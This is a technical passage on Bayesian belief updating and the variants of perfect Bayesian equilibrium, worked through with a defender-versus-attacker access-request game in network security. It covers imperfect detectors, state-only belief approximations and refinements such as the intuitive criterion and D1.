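bᵢᵏ⁺¹(θⱼ | hᵏ⁺¹, θᵢ) = bᵢᵏ(θⱼ | hᵏ, θᵢ) σⱼᵏ(aⱼᵏ | hᵏ, θⱼ) / Σ bᵢᵏ(θ′ | hᵏ, θᵢ) σⱼᵏ(aⱼᵏ | hᵏ, θ′),

where the sum runs over all the types θ′ that player j might have. The numerator is the probability that the other player has type θⱼ and takes this action. The denominator is the probability of the action whatever the type. If it is zero, the rule gives no answer, and the definition of equilibrium has to deal with that case separately.

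This is the version in the 2018 chapter. In the 2019 version, Huang and Zhu also multiply the numerator and every term of the denominator by the probability of player i's own action. This factor normally cancels. But if a defender takes an action that her own strategy gave probability zero, the fraction becomes 0/0, and she can learn nothing from the user's action. The chapter's version doesn't have this problem.

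Bayes' rule is easier to apply with odds. The new odds of one type against another are the old odds multiplied by the first type's probability of taking the observed action divided by the second's.

In the access-request game with private types on both sides, d = 0.5 means that half of all defenders are sophisticated. At this value, in the equilibrium with requests, legitimate users always ask and attackers ask with probability 0.2. The sophisticated defender permits with probability 0.6, and the primitive one always permits. Half of the users are attackers, so the odds that a user is an attacker start at 1 to 1. An attacker is one fifth as likely to ask as a legitimate user, so a request lowers the odds to 1 to 5, a probability of 1/6. The other updates work the same way.

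| Who is learning | What they see | How likely it is | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | A request | 0.6 | Attacker: 1/6 |
| Defender | No request | 0.4 | Attacker: 1 |
| User | A permission | 0.8 | Sophisticated: 0.375 |
| User | A restriction | 0.2 | Sophisticated: 1 |

After seeing a request, the defender assigns a lower probability, 1/6, to the user being hostile. This is also the share of hostile requests at which a sophisticated defender breaks even, just as 2/7 was the break-even share in the original game.

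Two of the beliefs in the table are certainties that should not be taken too literally. A user who does not ask must be an attacker only because every legitimate user in this equilibrium asks. If 5 per cent of legitimate users failed to ask, for example because they were on holiday, silence would raise the probability of an attacker to 0.94 rather than 1. The difference matters in a long game because Bayes' rule can never move a belief away from 0 or 1, so a defender who has become certain will ignore all later evidence.

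The user's half of the table relies on another simplifying assumption of the formal model, that every user sees the defender's move at the next stage, even those who made no request. In practice, a user learns how she treats requests only by making one. An attacker who wants to learn her type must therefore risk a refusal, in which case he loses 3 or 8.

### What observation can teach

A player can learn nothing from observing a move without also knowing the strategies behind it. The defender can treat a request as reassuring only because she knows that attackers ask less often than employees do. If attackers asked 40 per cent of the time while she believed the rate was 20 per cent, she would put the probability of an attacker at 1/6 when it was 2/7. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, point out that this makes such games circular, because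 the players choose strategies based on their beliefs but need to know the strategies to work out those beliefs.

Beliefs must also average back to the prior. Before the user moves, the defender expects a request with probability 0.6, so the average of her possible new beliefs is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5. The user's average is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. In general, the probability of an action times the belief that follows it is b(θ)σ(a | θ), and summing this over all actions gives b(θ), the belief before the move. A defender who expects her suspicion to rise on average should therefore already be more suspicious.

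A user knows his own type, so his forecast is different. He expects the defender's belief to move towards the truth on average. An attacker expects her average belief that he is an attacker to be 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.83, while a legitimate user expects it to be 1/6.

As players see more actions, their beliefs become more accurate on average, but not in every case. Huang and Zhu write in the chapter that the improvement is steady, but a sophisticated defender permits 60 per cent of requests, and each permission lowers the users' belief that she is sophisticated. If both types of defender kept to their rules, three permissions in a row would reduce that belief from 0.5 to 0.18. A sophisticated defender would produce such a run about one time in five.

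If all types behave identically, which game theorists call pooling, nobody learns anything, because the ratio of probabilities is 1. In the equilibrium where nobody makes a request, the defender keeps her prior. She also keeps it when attackers are rare enough for everyone to make a request. For example, if one user in a hundred is an attacker, then one request in a hundred is hostile.

In Huang and Zhu's one-sided model, the user's type can be any number between 0 and 1 and measures how much damage he can do. At the final stage, users above some threshold attack and users below it do nothing, so the defender learns only which side of the threshold a user is on. If the threshold falls outside the range of types, all users act alike and she learns nothing.

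### Seeing alerts instead of moves

All of this assumes that the players see each other's moves. This is reasonable for a request for privileges, because a server has to receive the request and can record it. In the chapter, Huang and Zhu limit the user's actions to behaviour of this kind, which the defender can read in her log files. But stealthy attackers also do things that leave no clear record, such as copying files with a stolen password. The defender then has to rely on a detector.

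Huang and Zhu describe such a detector in 2019, and note that legitimate users also set it off. An attacker can use the anonymity network Tor to smuggle data out, while an employee may use it for privacy. Programmers scramble code to hide malware, but also to stop competitors from copying their work. In the equations, however, the players update their beliefs using the true actions rather than the alerts.

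#### The update for an imperfect detector

Suppose for now that attackers always use some stealthy technique and legitimate users never do. Let β be the detector's true positive rate, the probability of an alert when someone uses the technique, and α its false positive rate, the probability of an alert when nobody does. If the defender's belief before the alert is p, then afterwards it is

βp / (βp + α(1 − p)).

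A fairly good detector might have β = 0.9 and α = 0.05. If half of all users are attackers, an alert raises the probability that a user is an attacker to 0.95. If one user in a hundred is an attacker, an alert raises that probability to only 0.15. Among 10,000 users, the detector would then flag 90 of the 100 attackers and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate users, so most alerts would be false. The prior of 0.5 in the access-request game therefore makes alerts look much more convincing than they would be on an ordinary network.

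A second alert about the same user would raise the probability from 0.15 to 0.77 if the two alerts were independent, but often they won't be. An employee who uses Tor every day may set off the same false alarm every day, and a defender who multiplied the likelihood ratios each time would soon be nearly certain that the employee was an attacker.

Attackers can also act less often. If an attacker uses the technique with probability 0.2 at each stage, his chance of setting off an alert is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. With one attacker in a hundred users, an alert now raises the probability of an attacker to only 0.04. In general, the probability of an observation o from a user of type θ is

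P(o | θ) = Σ σ(a | θ) λ(o | a),

where λ(o | a) is the probability that the detector produces o after action a, and the sum runs over the user's actions. Bayes' rule then works as before, with P(o | θ) in place of σ(a | θ). Because the attacker's strategy is part of this formula, the defender cannot work out what an alert means from the detector's specifications alone.

#### Updating on a move and an alert

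*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) combines visible moves with alerts. A sender with a private type transmits a message, which may be honest or deceptive. A detector raises an alert with probability β if the message is deceptive and α if it is honest. The receiver updates its beliefs first on the message and then on whether there was an alert. Either side of a cyber conflict can be the sender. A defender, for example, deceives by disguising a honeypot as a real computer, and attackers have built tools to spot the disguise.

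The same two steps work in the access-request game. After a request, the defender thinks there is a 1/6 chance that the user is an attacker. If she has a detector that flags 90 per cent of hostile requests and 5 per cent of legitimate ones, an alert raises this to 0.78, and the absence of an alert lowers it to 0.02. (This holds the players' behaviour fixed. With such a detector in place, they would presumably change it.)

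Detectors make pooling less effective as a disguise. If both types of sender use the same messages equally often, the receiver learns nothing from the message but can still learn from the alarm. Pawlick and colleagues found that detectors with high true positive rates encourage more honest behaviour than detectors with low false positive rates. In some of their numerical results, an accurate detector even helped the deceptive sender. One possible reason, based on the figures above, is that an attacker who evades a good detector is better off than one who never faced it, because the defender's estimate of the chance that he is hostile falls from 1/6 to 0.02.

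#### Tracking an attacker's position

Alerts can also help a defender work out how far an attacker has got. Kim and colleagues divide the network into parts and assign a probability to each phase of an attack in each part. Every alert has its own true and false alert rates, and they assume that alerts are independent once the attacker's position is fixed. After each time slot, the defender updates her belief in two steps. She first predicts where the attacker could have moved, and then gives more weight to the positions that would best explain the alerts she has just seen:

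new belief in s′ ∝ P(alerts | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, her action) × old belief in s.

The sum runs over the attacker's possible earlier positions s, and ∝ means that she rescales the results to add up to 1.

The defender's action appears in this formula because she can block traffic between parts of the network. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that an attacker is ready to cross into the next part, and that an attacker who is ready crosses half the time. Before looking at the alerts, she should assign probability 0.2 to his having just crossed if she did not block the traffic, and 0 if she did.

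### Unseen moves and partially observed games

Kim and colleagues give their attacker fixed probabilities of moving from one phase to the next, so he never adapts to the defender, leaving her as the only decision-maker. As in a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and her action. Because she cannot see the state, her problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

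*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), on the operational technology that runs industrial equipment, defines the defender's belief as the probability of each state given everything she has observed and done. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), an automated defender receives delayed signs of damage but never sees the attacker's location or plan. The researchers tested this defender against two attackers with fixed policies, one that heads straight for the main server and one that sweeps the network first.

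In a POMDP, the decision-maker can replace the entire record of observations and actions with her current belief about the state without loss. This is harder with a strategic attacker, because he cares about what the defender believes.

When both players see all the moves and their types are independent, the attacker can work out the defender's belief. If he makes a request, he knows that she now puts the probability of an attacker at 1/6. If she sees private alerts instead, he does not know whether his last move set one off, so he needs a belief about her belief, and she has to consider what he thinks she has seen. Harsanyi's types were meant to prevent this regress of beliefs about beliefs, but here it starts again at every stage. The defender also needs a joint belief about the user's type and unseen past moves, since an attacker who has already stolen a password will behave differently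 from one who has not.

The attacker also sees the defender's moves imperfectly. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) considers a defender who can wipe a machine and reinstall its software, and who detects the attacker's probes only some of the time. The attacker notices when she wipes a machine he controls, but has to probe any other machine to find out whether she has wiped it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) includes a case in which the attacker has only a probabilistic belief about where the defender has placed her protections, and she does not know which belief he has.

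Ouyang and colleagues developed a method for some games of this sort. They mention cyber-security as an example of a setting where the defender cannot directly detect the attacker's activities. Each player in their model has a private state that changes over time, and all players see the same noisy signals about it, so they can all calculate the same public belief. But they also assume that everybody sees all the actions, so the defender can miss a change in the attacker's private state but sees every action the attacker takes. In 2019, Huang and Zhu left games with partially observable actions and states to future work. Huang and Zhu's model is best suited to intrusions in which the important moves leave a record and the main uncertainty is about who made them.

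### Remembering only the state

Even when the players see every move, keeping the full history can be expensive. Huang and Zhu therefore replace it with the current state when they compute equilibria. Each player knows only the state and their own type, and updates on the change from one state to the next:

bᵢᵏ⁺¹(θⱼ | xᵏ⁺¹, θᵢ) = P(xᵏ⁺¹ | θⱼ, xᵏ, θᵢ) bᵢᵏ(θⱼ | xᵏ, θᵢ) / Σ P(xᵏ⁺¹ | θ′, xᵏ, θᵢ) bᵢᵏ(θ′ | xᵏ, θᵢ).

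They find the probability of a transition by adding the probabilities of all pairs of moves that could have caused it. They call the result a Markov belief and describe it as an approximation to the full update. The approximation can be poor because it also averages over the player's own move.

#### An example of the error

In the original access-request game, only the user has a private type. In the equilibrium with requests, legitimate users always ask, attackers ask with probability 0.4, and the defender permits a request with probability 0.6. Suppose the game then enters one of two states, high access if the user asked and the defender permitted it, and low access otherwise.

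An attacker ends up with low access with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, and a legitimate user does so with probability 0.4. If a defender with a prior of 0.5 sees low access and uses the state-only rule, the updated probability that the user is an attacker is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.20), or about 0.655.

But the defender knows whether she permitted or restricted. If she restricted, every user would have low access, so she learns nothing from the state and should keep her prior of 0.5. If she permitted, a legitimate user would have high access, so a user with low access must be an attacker. If she can also see whether the user asked, she can infer more about the user's type.

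| What the defender uses, after low access | Case | Share of cases | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | All | 100% | 0.655 |
| State and her own move | She restricted | 69% | 0.5 |
| | She permitted | 31% | 1 |
| Full history | He asked and she restricted | 48% | 2/7 |
| | He did not ask | 52% | 1 |

The state-only belief is the correct average over these cases but is wrong in each of them. Under this belief, an employee whose request she has just refused looks more suspicious than he did before he asked, although asking should have made him look more innocent.

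To see how much the error might lower the defender's payoff, suppose she can run a check that reduces it by 3 but prevents a loss of 5 if the user is an attacker. The check is worth running when the probability of an attacker is above 0.6. With the state-only belief, she checks every user with low access, for an average gain of 5 × 0.655 − 3 = 0.28. If she remembers her own move, she checks only when she permitted, and the average gain is 0.62. With the full history, she checks only users who did not ask, and the average gain is 1.03. The calculation again holds the users' behaviour fixed, but an attacker who knew her rule might well respond to it.

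#### When a state is an adequate summary

In the 2018 chapter, Huang and Zhu call the state a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that it retains everything relevant. If the players' strategies depend only on the state and their types, this is true for anyone who knows the current state and both types and wants to predict what happens next. But the defender does not know the user's type, and the user's past moves are evidence about it.

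Tang and colleagues show that a player can replace the history with a summary if, for every available action, the summary predicts the player's expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. They prove that this holds if each player's summary gives the same beliefs as the full history about the underlying state and the other players' summaries, which is easier to check. In Huang and Zhu's model the user's summary includes his type, so the defender's summary has to preserve her belief about his type. Low access alone does not preserve this belief, because the probability she assigns can be either 2/7 or 1 when access is low. Tang and colleagues also make the standard assumption of perfect recall, which means that players remember everything they have seen and done.

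The state-only rule has a second problem when different routes lead to the same state. Two users may reach the same privilege level, one from a manager's computer and one from a junior employee's. The updated belief is supposed to depend only on the current state, but the formula calculates it using the earlier state, so it can give two values for the same belief. A player who remembered only the current state would have to average over the routes, weighting each by how likely it was.

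The shortcut gives correct beliefs when the state reveals the relevant moves. With the three access levels described earlier, high and medium access both show that the user asked, and low access shows that he did not. The defender's beliefs after the first stage are then 2/7, 2/7 and 1, as they should be. The error in the example comes entirely from merging medium access with low.

The shortcut is also probably unnecessary in short games. Huang and Zhu's example has three stages. Each player has three possible actions at the first stage and two at the second, so there are at most 9 × 4 = 36 histories of moves by the start of the last stage, compared with four states. The reduction would be much greater in a game with dozens of stages.

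#### Adding the belief to the state

An obvious fix is to add the current belief to the state. Huang and Zhu do something similar in their one-sided model, where the defender counts the user's suspicious moves and derives her belief from the count. This kind of fix works perfectly in a POMDP.

In a game it can fail even if the beliefs are correct. Tang and colleagues prove this with a small zero-sum game. Alice privately sees the result of a fair coin toss, then either leaves the coin as it is or turns it over. Bob sees which she did but never sees the coin, and picks "up" or "down". Alice wins 2 if the coin shows heads after her move and Bob picks "up", 1 if it shows tails and he picks "down", and nothing otherwise. She gets a bonus c, less than 1/3, for leaving the coin alone.

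In equilibrium, Bob believes that the coin shows heads with probability 1/3 whether or not Alice turned it over, which makes him indifferent between up and down. But he has to choose up with probability 1/3 − c if she left the coin alone and 1/3 + c if she turned it over. Otherwise, the bonus would change what she wants to do, and his belief would no longer be correct. A strategy that depends only on his belief would choose up with the same probability in both cases, so the game has no equilibrium in strategies of that kind. A defender may likewise have to respond differently to two histories that leave her equally suspicious.

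## What perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires

Bayes' rule determines a player's new belief only after a move that had some chance of happening in equilibrium. Other moves still matter, because the expected response to a move can be the reason no type makes it. In the access-request game, for example, everybody may stay away because they think a request would fail.

### Empty threats

Suppose everybody knows that the user is legitimate, and the defender chooses her response after seeing his request. In one Nash equilibrium he asks, she permits, and both get 1. In another, her strategy is to restrict, so he does not ask, and both get 0. This is an equilibrium because he would lose 1 by asking, and she cannot raise her payoff by changing her response to a request he never makes. But if he did ask, she would get 1 by permitting and −1 by restricting, so she would have no reason to carry out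 what game theorists call an empty threat.

The usual remedy is subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame starts at a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened, and it contains everything that can follow. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A request from a known employee starts a subgame in which the defender's only optimal action is to permit it, so subgame perfection rules out the empty threat.

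This remedy fails when the user may be an attacker. A request no longer starts a subgame, because the defender does not know who sent it. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, notes that in multi-stage games with incomplete information the only subgame is usually the whole game, even if the players see each other's actions. In that case, every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

For example, give the defender a third response, wiping the server, which gives her −4 and the user −10, whatever his type. If she would wipe the server after any request, no user makes one. These strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium that is also subgame perfect, even though wiping the server is never her best response. If p is the probability that a request is hostile, permitting it gives her 1 − 3p and restricting it gives her 4p − 1. The larger of these is always at least 1/7, while wiping the server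 gives her −4.

### Beliefs at every point

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, ruled out such threats by requiring every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. We can check this only if we know what the player believes when she makes the decision, including at points that the equilibrium never reaches. An equilibrium therefore specifies both the strategies and a belief for every point at which somebody moves. This pair is called an assessment.

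Let Uᵢ(σᵢ, σⱼ | hᵏ, θᵢ) be the total payoff that player i, with type θᵢ, expects from stage k onwards after the history hᵏ, given the belief bᵢᵏ(θⱼ | hᵏ, θᵢ). Sequential rationality requires

Uᵢ(σᵢ, σⱼ | hᵏ, θᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ′, σⱼ | hᵏ, θᵢ)

for every history, every type and every alternative strategy σᵢ′. Bayesian Nash equilibrium imposes this inequality only at the start of the game.

Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, states the requirement in terms of continuation games. Each history, together with the players' beliefs after it, defines a new Bayesian game in which those beliefs replace the priors. The strategies must form a Bayesian equilibrium in every such game. The threat to wipe the server fails this test whatever the defender believes.

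All versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium require sequential rationality. They differ in how they connect beliefs to strategies, mainly in what a player may believe after seeing an action that has zero probability under the equilibrium strategies.

### From weak to sequential equilibrium

#### Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the least demanding version, applies Bayes' rule only on the equilibrium path. After a move of probability zero, a player may hold any beliefs, then and for the rest of the game. Suppose that in equilibrium no user asks for access, but one does, and the defender now puts the probability that the user is an attacker at 0.8. The user then opens a connection that attackers open half the time and employees a quarter of the time. Bayes' rule would raise the probability to 0.89, but weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium also allows the defender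 to become certain that the user is an employee, because the game has already left the equilibrium path.

#### Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium*, gave a stricter definition for finite multi-stage games in which the players see all actions and have independent types. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, summarises their conditions on beliefs as follows:

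1. The new belief about a player's type depends only on the earlier public history and that player's own latest action.
2. The belief follows Bayes' rule from one stage to the next wherever the rule applies.
3. Beliefs about the types of different players are independent of each other.

The first condition prevents players from "signalling what they don't know". The defender has no private information about the user's type, so her own move cannot be evidence about it. The second condition applies to the example of the connection. After the surprise, the defender may start from 0.8 or any other number, but she then has to update it by Bayes' rule until the user does something else that her current belief rules out. The third condition matters most for a defender who watches several users, since a surprise from one should not change her beliefs about the others.

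*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, also requires, as a consequence of independence, that all the other players hold the same belief about a given player, whatever their own types. A sophisticated defender and a primitive one who see the same surprising request must therefore draw the same conclusion.

Many security models fall outside this definition, such as those where the defender sees alerts instead of actions, or where attackers seek out weak networks, which makes the types correlated.

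#### Watson's plain consistency

Watson's own condition works in more general games, including infinite ones. Suppose a player treats two parts of the game, L and M, as independent, and then learns one fact about each, E and F. If E had positive probability, her new belief about L must be

b′(X) = b(X | E) for every event X that concerns L,

even if F was a complete surprise. Watson calls this plain consistency. The modeller can impose it everywhere or only where it seems useful.

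One of Watson's examples can be read as a vendor choosing how a laboratory will test its product. The product is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the vendor does not know which. A customer gains 1 by buying a sound product, loses 2 by buying an unsound one, and gets 0 by declining. The vendor's best test passes all sound products and half of the unsound ones. A product that passes is sound with probability 2/3, which is just enough for the customer to buy, so the vendor sells with probability 3/4.

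There is also a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the vendor picks a perfectly accurate test and makes a sale only half the time. The vendor avoids the laxer test because a customer who saw a pass from it would be certain the product was unsound. That makes no sense, because the vendor knew nothing about the product when it chose the test. Plain consistency fixes the customer's belief at 2/3 and so removes this equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to a defender who unexpectedly changes her detector's settings. The change affects what an alert means, but it is not itself evidence about the user.

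#### Bonanno's plausibility order

Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, ranks all histories from most to least plausible. An action keeps a history's rank if the strategies give that action positive probability, and lowers it otherwise. A surprised player gives positive probability to the most plausible histories that fit what she has seen, and to no others. Within each rank, the probabilities must follow Bayes' rule.

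This definition applies to every finite game. If neither an attacker nor an employee requests access in equilibrium, a request from either is less plausible than silence, but one request may be more plausible than the other, or they may be equally plausible. A single unexpected request can therefore still lead to any belief about who sent it.

Bonanno's and Watson's versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium overlap, but neither implies the other. Watson points out that Bonanno's version does not require players to update separately on independent parts of the game, but does require different players to agree more closely about what an unexpected event means.

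#### Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson derived beliefs by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. If every player takes every action with some tiny probability, no history has probability zero, and Bayes' rule gives a belief after every history. An assessment is consistent if it is the limit of such strategies and their beliefs as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational.

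Consistency requires beliefs to respect what each player could have known, and it requires all players to explain a deviation in the same way. Manea mentions the objection that different players need not have the same explanation for something that should never have happened. He also gives the usual reply, that equilibrium analysis already assumes players agree about each other's strategies.

The condition is also hard to interpret. Kreps and Wilson claimed that every consistent belief is "structurally consistent", meaning that a player could explain what she has seen with a single alternative hypothesis about how everyone had played. Kreps and Ramey disputed this in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987), and Bonanno reports that they produced a game in which every sequential equilibrium violates structural consistency.

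### Which version implies which

| Version | Games it covers | Beliefs after a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Finite | Anything |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | Finite, with observed actions and independent types | Free at first, then Bayes' rule; only a player's own actions affect beliefs about that player |
| Watson | Finite and infinite | Bayes' rule for each independent part of the game that is not itself surprising |
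| Bonanno | Finite | Only the most plausible histories |
| Kreps and Wilson | Finite | Limits of beliefs under small mistakes |

In finite games where players remember everything they have seen and done, every sequential equilibrium satisfies all the other definitions that apply to the game. Each of those definitions is at least as strict as weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which implies Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Watson and Bonanno each prove that their versions imply subgame perfection. The weak version does not, because it allows a player to hold beliefs within a subgame that contradict the players' strategies there.

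Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite game of this kind has a sequential equilibrium, and therefore an equilibrium of every weaker kind. This result covers Huang and Zhu's two-sided model, which has finitely many types, actions and stages, as long as the players remember the full history. Myerson and Reny (2020) report in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals* that there is no general existence theorem for perfect Bayesian equilibrium in infinite games. The one-sided model in which the user's type can be any number between 0 and 1 therefore needs its own existence proof.

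Researchers disagree about which version to use. Manea prefers sequential equilibrium because different authors mean different things by perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Watson replies that applied researchers rarely use sequential equilibrium, since constructing the sequences of mistakes is cumbersome and many applications have infinitely many actions. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) chose Bonanno's version for their algorithm in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* because a computer can check it more easily.

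The term "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" alone often doesn't make clear which definition is meant. Watson looked at ten articles about players who send or design information, published in 2022 and 2023 in the five leading general-interest economics journals. One did not formally define the version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium it used, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game.

### Huang and Zhu's definitions

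In 2019, Huang and Zhu defined their equilibrium by two conditions. Sequential rationality requires that, from every stage and state onwards, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. Belief consistency requires players to update their beliefs by the rule that uses only the state. Strategies that meet the first condition under a given sequence of beliefs form an ε-dynamic Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If they also meet the second, they form an ε-perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium. When ε is zero, these equilibria are called DBNE and PBNE.

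#### Equilibrium under given beliefs

A DBNE need not be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, despite its name. Suppose half of all users are attackers, but the modeller sets the defender's belief that a requester is an attacker to 0.1. She then permits every request, and every user makes one. These strategies are a DBNE, and she expects a payoff of 0.7 from each request. But half of the requests come from attackers, so she gets −0.5 on average and would get 1 by restricting.

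Huang and Zhu value DBNE because its strategies remain optimal at every state, including states that the equilibrium never reaches. However, the strategies are optimal only for the given beliefs. DBNE is useful for finding strategies in a step of a calculation that holds beliefs fixed, but it does not predict behaviour until the beliefs have been checked.

PBNE includes that check but uses the state-only update. When relevant moves can't be inferred from the state, the result may again not be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In the earlier example, the defender sees only that a user has low access and checks everyone. Her strategy is the best of those that depend only on the state, but a defender who remembered earlier play would switch to a different one.

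#### What the ε allows

Huang and Zhu apply ε at every state, which is stricter than applying it once at the start. Suppose one user in a hundred is an attacker, every user makes a request, and a flawless detector flags each hostile request before the defender responds. At a state that records the alert, permitting the request gives the defender 5 less than restricting it. Averaged from the start of the game, the loss is only 0.05, so if the condition applied only there, a defender who ignored the detector completely would satisfy it with ε = 0.05.

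Myerson and Reny show that, in a finite game, a set of strategies belongs to a sequential equilibrium exactly when, for every ε above zero, there are strategies arbitrarily close to it that give every action positive probability and are within ε of optimal after every observation. Huang and Zhu's definition of approximate equilibrium does not require every action to have positive probability, so making ε smaller in their model does not guarantee that the strategies approach a sequential equilibrium.

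### Returning to the prior

Huang and Zhu add the rule that players who remember the full history return to the prior belief when Bayes' rule does not apply. This rule can change which strategies are optimal, even though it looks neutral.

#### An attacker who starts afresh

In a network where one user in a hundred is an attacker, the defender has identified one of them, perhaps because he touched a honeypot, so her belief that he is an attacker is 1. She restricts his requests, and he should stop making any. If he makes one anyway, he has done something that had probability zero in her model, and her belief drops from 1 to 0.01.

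The attacker loses 3 when the defender refuses this request. But if she goes back to permitting everything at a belief of 0.01, as in the equilibrium where everybody asks, he gains 2 at each later stage. With two stages left, he ends up 1 better off than if he had not asked. This deviation benefits him only if the request has probability zero for a known attacker in equilibrium. If known attackers made such requests even occasionally, Bayes' rule would apply and her belief would stay at 1.

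Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions permit this reset, since they allow any belief after a surprise of this kind. The reset is sometimes sensible. For example, a user who looked like an attacker because he made no request, and who then makes one, may be an employee back from holiday. But there seems little reason to reset the belief about a user who has touched a honeypot because he makes an unexpected request. The conditions would also let a modeller keep the belief at 1, but Huang and Zhu's rule requires the reset.

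#### A defender who forgets

The extra factor in the 2019 formula, the probability of the player's own action, causes a different problem. In the two-sided game with d = 0.5, the primitive defender permits every request. If she refuses one by mistake, the request should still lower her belief that the user is an attacker from 0.5 to 1/6. But because her refusal had probability zero, the formula gives 0.5 instead.

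She prefers to restrict whenever the probability of an attacker is above 2/7. If the same user asked again and she faced the same choice, she would now refuse him on purpose. The reset also erases everything she learnt at earlier stages, so a long record of good behaviour would not help him.

This does violate Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions, because the defender's own move changes her belief about the user.

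#### A game with no equilibrium

The existence theorem relies on being able to choose players' beliefs after an action that has zero probability in equilibrium. Fixing these beliefs in advance can leave a game with no equilibrium.

Suppose employees have no use for the privilege that users can request, so an employee loses 1 by asking, whatever the defender does. One user in a hundred is an attacker, the other payoffs are as before, and the defender responds after seeing the request. Employees never ask. If attackers never ask either, the rule sets the defender's belief that a requester is an attacker to 0.01. She would then permit a request, so attackers want to ask. But if attackers ask with any positive probability, every request comes from an attacker, so the defender restricts and attackers no longer want to ask.

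In the obvious ordinary perfect Bayesian equilibrium, nobody asks, and the defender would treat any request as hostile. Huang and Zhu's approximate version allows a solution close to this one. If attackers ask with probability ε/3, each loses ε on average, which the definition allows. These rare requests are enough for Bayes' rule to apply and keep the defender's belief at 1.

### Testing the equilibrium in which nobody asks

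In the original access-request game, where half of the users are attackers, Bayes' rule determines every belief in the equilibrium with requests, because requesting and not requesting access both have positive probability. The other equilibrium, in which nobody requests access, depends on what the defender would believe if someone did.

If the defender responds after seeing the request, she is willing to restrict whenever p, the probability that the request is hostile, is at least the break-even value of 2/7. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any such belief. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions do too, because the unexpected request is the user's own first move.

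Sequential equilibrium allows it too. Suppose attackers and employees each ask by mistake with the same small probability. Bayes' rule then gives a belief of 0.5 however small that probability is, so the limit is also 0.5, and she restricts. Varying how often each type makes mistakes can produce any belief from 0 to 1. Cho and Sobel (1990) point out in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* that, in general, consistency does not restrict beliefs after a signal that nobody sends.

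The explanation becomes less plausible when attackers are rare. If they make up one user in a hundred, an attacker has to be about 40 times as likely as an employee to ask by mistake before the defender's belief reaches 2/7. Sequential equilibrium also allows this belief. Huang and Zhu's return to the prior would instead set her belief to 0.01, so she would permit the request and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

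#### The intuitive criterion

Some theorists try to narrow the possible beliefs by asking who could have gained from the surprising move. The intuitive criterion does this in three steps, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out formally in *Signaling Games*.

1. For each type, find the highest payoff it could get from the move if the receiver responded optimally to some belief. If this is less than the type's equilibrium payoff, exclude the type.
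2. Let the receiver hold only beliefs that give the excluded types probability zero.
3. If some type would now do better than in equilibrium whichever of the remaining optimal responses the receiver chose, the equilibrium fails.

When nobody asks, both types get 0. A request could earn an attacker as much as 2 and an employee as much as 1, because permitting is optimal for a defender who thinks the request is probably innocent. So the criterion excludes neither type. The defender may still believe that the user is an attacker and restrict, which would give an attacker −3 and an employee −1. Neither type is sure to gain by asking, so the equilibrium satisfies the criterion.

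The equilibrium in which nobody makes a request would fail the criterion if attackers had nothing to gain. Suppose the server logged privileged accounts so closely that an attacker lost 1 even when the defender permitted his request. The criterion would then rule out attackers as the source of a request, so the defender would have to conclude that any request came from an employee. She would permit it, and employees would therefore make requests.

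#### The D1 criterion

D1, which comes from work by Banks and Sobel (1987), also compares how easily each type could be tempted. For a type θ, let D(θ) be the set of optimal responses that would make it strictly prefer the surprising move to its equilibrium payoff, and D⁰(θ) the set that would make it indifferent. The receiver must give θ probability zero if there is another type θ′ for which

D(θ) ∪ D⁰(θ) ⊆ D(θ′),

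provided that D(θ′) is not empty. In other words, θ′ strictly wants to make the move whenever θ is even willing to. An equilibrium fails if no optimal response to the remaining beliefs would keep every type from making the move.

Let q be the probability that the defender permits the request. She is indifferent when p is 2/7, so every q from 0 to 1 is an optimal response to some belief. As in the one-stage game, an attacker is willing to ask when q is at least 0.6, and an employee strictly wants to ask when q is above 0.5. An employee therefore strictly wants to ask whenever an attacker is willing to, but at q = 0.55 only the employee would ask.

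D1 therefore requires the defender to believe that an unexpected request comes from an employee. Her best response is to permit it. The employee then gets a payoff of 1 from asking instead of 0 from not asking, so the equilibrium in which nobody asks fails D1.

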